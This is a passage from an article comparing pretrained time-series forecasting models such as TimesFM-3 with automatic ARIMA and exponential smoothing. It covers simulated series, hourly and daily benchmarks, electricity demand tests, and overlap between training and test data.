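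Prophet models a series as a function of the date, whereas TimesFM-3 has no calendar. TimesFM-3 therefore can't allow for a public holiday tomorrow unless the user adds a holiday variable. It also accepts temperature forecasts and planned promotions as variables.

### How much history the models can use

These networks can only process a limited amount of history at once. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, give the maximum for TimesFM-3's software as 15,360 observations. For t0-alpha it is 8,192. How many yearly cycles this covers depends on the recording interval:

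| Interval | TimesFM-3 | t0-alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 160 days | 85 days |
| Half hour | 320 days | 171 days |
| Hour | 640 days | 341 days |
| Day | 42 years | 22 years |

With hourly data, TimesFM-3 can use less than two years of history and t0-alpha less than one, while Prophet and MSTL require two years for a yearly cycle. The limit matters little for forecasting tomorrow's demand, because the last few weeks already reflect the time of year. To forecast next winter, a user can sum the hourly values into daily totals, which makes decades of history usable but removes the daily cycle.

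### Series from known processes

Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with automatic statistical methods on 7,200 artificial series. They generated the series themselves, so no model can have seen them in training. The series come from nine processes:

- three non-seasonal ARIMA processes
- a seasonal ARIMA process with a period of 12
- a seasonal exponential smoothing process with a period of 12
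- a level with one sudden jump
- growth that levels off
- demand with many zeros
- an autoregressive process whose variance changes over time

The comparison covered nine processes and four series lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), giving 36 scenarios with 200 simulated series each. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing came from the StatsForecast library and followed Hyndman and Khandakar's procedures. The statistical methods were given the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 was given only the past values.

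The table divides each method's average MASE by that of the best method in the same scenario:

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the shortest seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
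| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times. In typical scenarios the two were almost equal. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than automatic ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. The other 16 showed no clear difference, although the test would probably have missed differences smaller than about 6%.

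Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods and tests before making any forecasts, but they chose the worst ratio as a summary afterwards. The pattern held when they drew new parameters for every series and added outliers or more extreme noise. TimesFM-3's worst ratio then rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest among the statistical methods was between 2.09 and 2.32.

One of the figures reflects a software fault. On eight years of data from the seasonal ARIMA process, StatsForecast's exponential smoothing had a MASE of 2.41, while R's ets() had 1.04 on the same series. The StatsForecast function had fitted a seasonal pattern that barely changed. Replacing its result with R's would lower the 2.72 in the last column to 2.13.

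### Two years of monthly data

Automatic ARIMA had its worst result on the shortest seasonal series, which contain only two repetitions of the yearly cycle. These are the average MASE values on both seasonal processes:

| Process and length | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA, 24 months | 2.28 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 48 months | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
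| Seasonal ARIMA, 96 months | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Seasonal ARIMA, 200 months | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Exponential smoothing, 24 months | 1.57 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Exponential smoothing, 48 months | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| Exponential smoothing, 96 months | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| Exponential smoothing, 200 months | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.04 |

Automatic ARIMA chose a seasonal model for none of the 400 series when given 24 months of data, and for all of them when given 48 months. R's auto.arima() behaved the same way. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that two cycles are too few to estimate a seasonal model.

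A more specific reason is that auto.arima() requires a minimum series length for seasonal models. For monthly data, it needs at least 25 observations to use a seasonal difference and 36 to include seasonal terms. A 24-month series is therefore too short for either, whatever its values.

Estimating coefficients is only part of the problem. The seasonal naive forecast is itself an ARIMA model, ARIMA$(0,0,0)(0,1,0)_{12}$, with no coefficients to estimate. On the seasonal ARIMA series, its error was less than half that of the automatically selected model. An analyst who saw the same peak in both years could choose seasonal differencing by setting $D = 1$. The same problem arises with hourly data when a user specifies a weekly period but has only two weeks of history.

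Without seasonal terms, the search mostly chose models that use two to four recent values. Such models can produce a yearly cycle, but it fades as the forecast extends further ahead. Automatic exponential smoothing mostly chose models that forecast a flat line, which is probably why its errors were even larger than ARIMA's.

The result reverses with four or more years of data. Automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA series and 4% to 12% lower on the exponential smoothing series. Knowing the period may have helped automatic ARIMA, so Ebrahim and colleagues also gave TimesFM-3 the time of year, as a sine and cosine wave with a period of 12 months, but its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios. The seasonal ARIMA series are ideal conditions for automatic ARIMA, because its search includes the process that generated the data.

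The ratio of 2.22 also depends on including a competitor that uses the correct seasonal period. In one version of the experiment, the statistical methods used a period of 12 only if a test detected seasonality. Two years of data were too short for the test, so the seasonal naive method forecast without a seasonal period, and its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA series rose from 1.09 to 4.26. Automatic ARIMA's MASE stayed at 2.30. The best method was now TimesFM-3, at 1.45, so automatic ARIMA's ratio fell to 1.58. TimesFM-3's worst ratio in that version was 1.55.

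The pattern was similar but weaker on real monthly data. On 1,000 series from M4, using only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05 and automatic ARIMA 1.18. The scores were 0.96 and 1.02 with 48 months, and 0.93 and 0.94 with the full histories. Automatic ARIMA nearly caught up as the series got longer, but it never gained the clear lead it had on the artificial seasonal series.

### The price of choosing the orders

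Ebrahim and colleagues also tested an ARIMA model that was given the true orders, so that only the coefficients had to be estimated. Comparing it with automatic ARIMA comes close to measuring directly how much forecast accuracy is lost through automation, because the two differ mainly in whether the orders must be chosen from the data.

On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, selecting the orders automatically raised the error by 9.9% to 13.9% compared with using the true orders. For the simplest process, where each value depends only on the one before, the average MASE was 1.35 with the true orders, 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for automatic ARIMA. Across all four ARIMA processes and all series lengths, the model with the true orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 scenarios. TimesFM-3's advantage over automatic ARIMA on short non-seasonal series therefore came largely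 from mistakes in selecting the ARIMA model.

Some selection errors are almost inevitable with so little data. The search covers 21 combinations of $p$ and $q$, as well as the number of times to difference the series. In the simplest process, 70% of any deviation from the average remains after one step but less than 2% after twelve. If the function differences the series unnecessarily, its forecast stays near the latest value when it should return to the average.

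The 10% to 14% is best read as an upper limit on what an analyst could gain by choosing better orders for such series, because no analyst knows the true orders and real series seldom have any. It excludes gains from other information an analyst might add, such as holidays or temperatures. It also doesn't cover short seasonal series, because the model with the true orders usually failed to converge when fitted to 24 months of seasonal data.

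### Longer forecasts and other networks

TimesFM-3's low worst-case error doesn't extend to long horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the series and forecast 48 steps ahead. Excluding the process that levels off, the worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.41 for automatic ARIMA and 1.80 for TimesFM-3. On the longest series from the excluded process, growth had stopped near 200 before the forecast began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step. TimesFM-3's MASE on these series was 8.4, compared with 2.5 for automatic ARIMA and 1.1 for repeating the last value.

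Other pretrained models were less reliable even over 12 steps. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 (the version before TimesFM-3), 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Three of these four were about as bad as automatic ARIMA or worse, so the results for TimesFM-3 are weak evidence about pretrained models in general.

On the series with many zeros, TimesFM-3's MASE was at least 21% lower than any general-purpose statistical method's. But a forecast of zero at every step had an even lower MASE, because about 70% of the values were zero and forecasting the median minimizes expected MASE. A shop that used either forecast to order stock would keep running out.

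A forecaster may choose between automatic ARIMA and a pretrained model on speed or licensing before considering accuracy. On seasonal series of 96 observations, automatic ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on a multi-core processor. The licence for TimesFM-3's weights excludes commercial use, so a firm would need a separate agreement or another model.

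Each of the 7,200 series had at most one seasonal cycle, with a period of 12, so the study can't show how TimesFM-3 handles a daily cycle inside a weekly one. The best evidence on that comes from benchmarks that include hourly and daily data.

### Hourly and daily benchmarks

GIFT-Eval consists of 97 forecasting tasks built from 23 collections of series. These collections make up 55 datasets if each recording interval is counted separately, including 13 hourly and 15 daily datasets. In September 2026, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error of the pretrained models that Meyer, Sole and colleagues compared on GIFT-Eval. Its MASE was on average 33% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

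*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained models with automatic statistical models more directly. It has 100 tasks, most with several forecast origins. The table shows how much lower each method's error was than that of the seasonal naive forecast. The TimesFM-3 result comes from Meyer, Sole and colleagues.

| Method | Reduction in MASE | Reduction in quantile loss | Seconds per 100 series |
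|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | – | 48.7% | – |
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 26.5% | 38.9% | 0.3 |
| Combination of statistical models | 16.4% | 20.7% | 147 |

The combination was the best of the statistical entries, which also included automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing. Chronos-2's MASE was 23% lower than the combination's, but Chronos-2 can use outside variables such as promotions. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt don't use them, and their errors were still 16% and 12% lower than the combination's. These wins are much clearer than TimesFM-3's over automatic ARIMA on the artificial series.

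Multiple seasonality may explain part of the difference, because automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing can use only one seasonal period. Shchur and colleagues also use a single period for each recording interval when calculating the MASE. The benchmark's hourly energy tasks require forecasts for the next 168 hours, so every forecast includes a weekend, which a model with only a daily period will forecast badly.

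The 21 methods in fev-bench don't include TBATS, MSTL or ARIMA with Fourier terms, so the results can't separate the benefit of pretraining from the benefit of handling more than one seasonal cycle. The overall scores combine tasks recorded at different intervals. Giving each group of intervals equal weight barely changed the ranking, so the hourly tasks alone don't explain the pretrained models' lead.

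An experiment with t0-alpha shows how much these models depend on a history that covers whole cycles. Meyer, Sole and colleagues limited the history on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks and measured the error of the whole predicted distribution. With only the last 64 observations, the error rose by 42% on hourly tasks but only 3.7% on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four hourly observations cover less than three days, too little to reveal a weekly cycle, while 64 daily observations cover nine weeks. With the last 1,024 observations, or about six weeks of hourly data, the error over all 12 tasks stayed within 5% of its level with the full history.

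The same work includes a test on hourly electricity demand in Victoria. The models forecast 24 hours ahead on each of 62 days at the end of 2024, using either three weeks or eleven months of history. These are the mean absolute errors in megawatts:

| Model | 512 hours of history | 8,192 hours of history | Temperature and holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 349 | 324 | yes |
| t0-beta | 369 | 335 | yes |
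| t0-alpha | 380 | 373 | yes |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 477 | 454 | no |
| Same hour a day earlier | 615 | 615 | no |

Even without outside variables, TimesFM-2.5 reduced the error of the naive forecast by 22% with three weeks of history and 26% with eleven months. The naive forecast was easy to beat because it repeats Friday's demand on Saturday and Sunday's on Monday. A forecast that repeated the same hour of the previous week would have better tested how well the model handles the weekly cycle. The models with outside variables also received the actual temperatures of the forecast day, so their results overstate what they could achieve in practice.

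The longer history reduced the errors of the four pretrained models in the table by 2% to 9%, but it was still 24 days short of a full year. For a forecast of Christmas Day 2024, it began in mid-January and so left out the previous Christmas. Any information about Victorian demand on that day had to come from the holiday variable or from training.

### Test data in the training data

Meyer, Sole and colleagues moved the Victorian test from 2014 data to 2024 data because a widely used training collection contains the 2014 demand series twice. With a similar amount of history, t0-alpha's error was 44% of the naive forecast's in the 2014 test and 62% in the 2024 test. Training on the 2014 data could explain part of this difference, but 2024 may also have been harder to forecast, since the naive forecast's error almost doubled.

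Automatic ARIMA uses only the past of the series it forecasts, so its training data doesn't include the test data. For pretrained models, this overlap is hard to avoid. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced 401 datasets through the publications on 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Some models were trained on Australian electricity demand, while others, including Chronos and an earlier TimesFM, were tested on it as supposedly unseen data. Copies are easy to miss; one, for example, has a different name and values divided by 1,000.

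Related series can leak information too. If a network has learned from demand in New South Wales during a heatwave, it may forecast demand in Victoria during the same heatwave better than it could have done at the time. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid that kept the test series, metro journeys, out of the training data. The mean absolute error for the metro was 248 when the training data for buses, trains and roads extended into the test period, and 439 when they stopped before it. These series were very closely related, so the effect in a large and varied training collection is probably smaller.

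fev-bench requires developers to report which tasks overlap with their models' training data. Shchur and colleagues then replace each model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt. The reported overlap was zero for Chronos-2, 1% of tasks for TiRex and 10% for TimesFM-2.5. Dropping ten affected tasks and one model with too many overlaps left the ranking unchanged, so known overlap doesn't explain the lead over statistical models. But the rule depends on honest and complete reports, and it doesn't count related series or the same data at a different recording interval.

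The safest test of a pretrained model uses data from after its training period. Ebrahim and colleagues ran such a test on 101 monthly economic series, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE (0.54, against 0.61 for TimesFM-3), but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because the model extended a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

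The work on t0 includes a test from the company Macrocosm on hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026. TimesFM-3 had a mean absolute error of $13.78 per megawatt-hour, compared with $23.57 for repeating the latest full day of prices. TimesFM-3 also had 21 outside variables, including weather and power plant outages, so its modelling of cycles accounts for only part of that gain. Neither this test nor the one on Victorian demand in 2024 included automatic ARIMA, TBATS or a regression that an analyst specified for the series.
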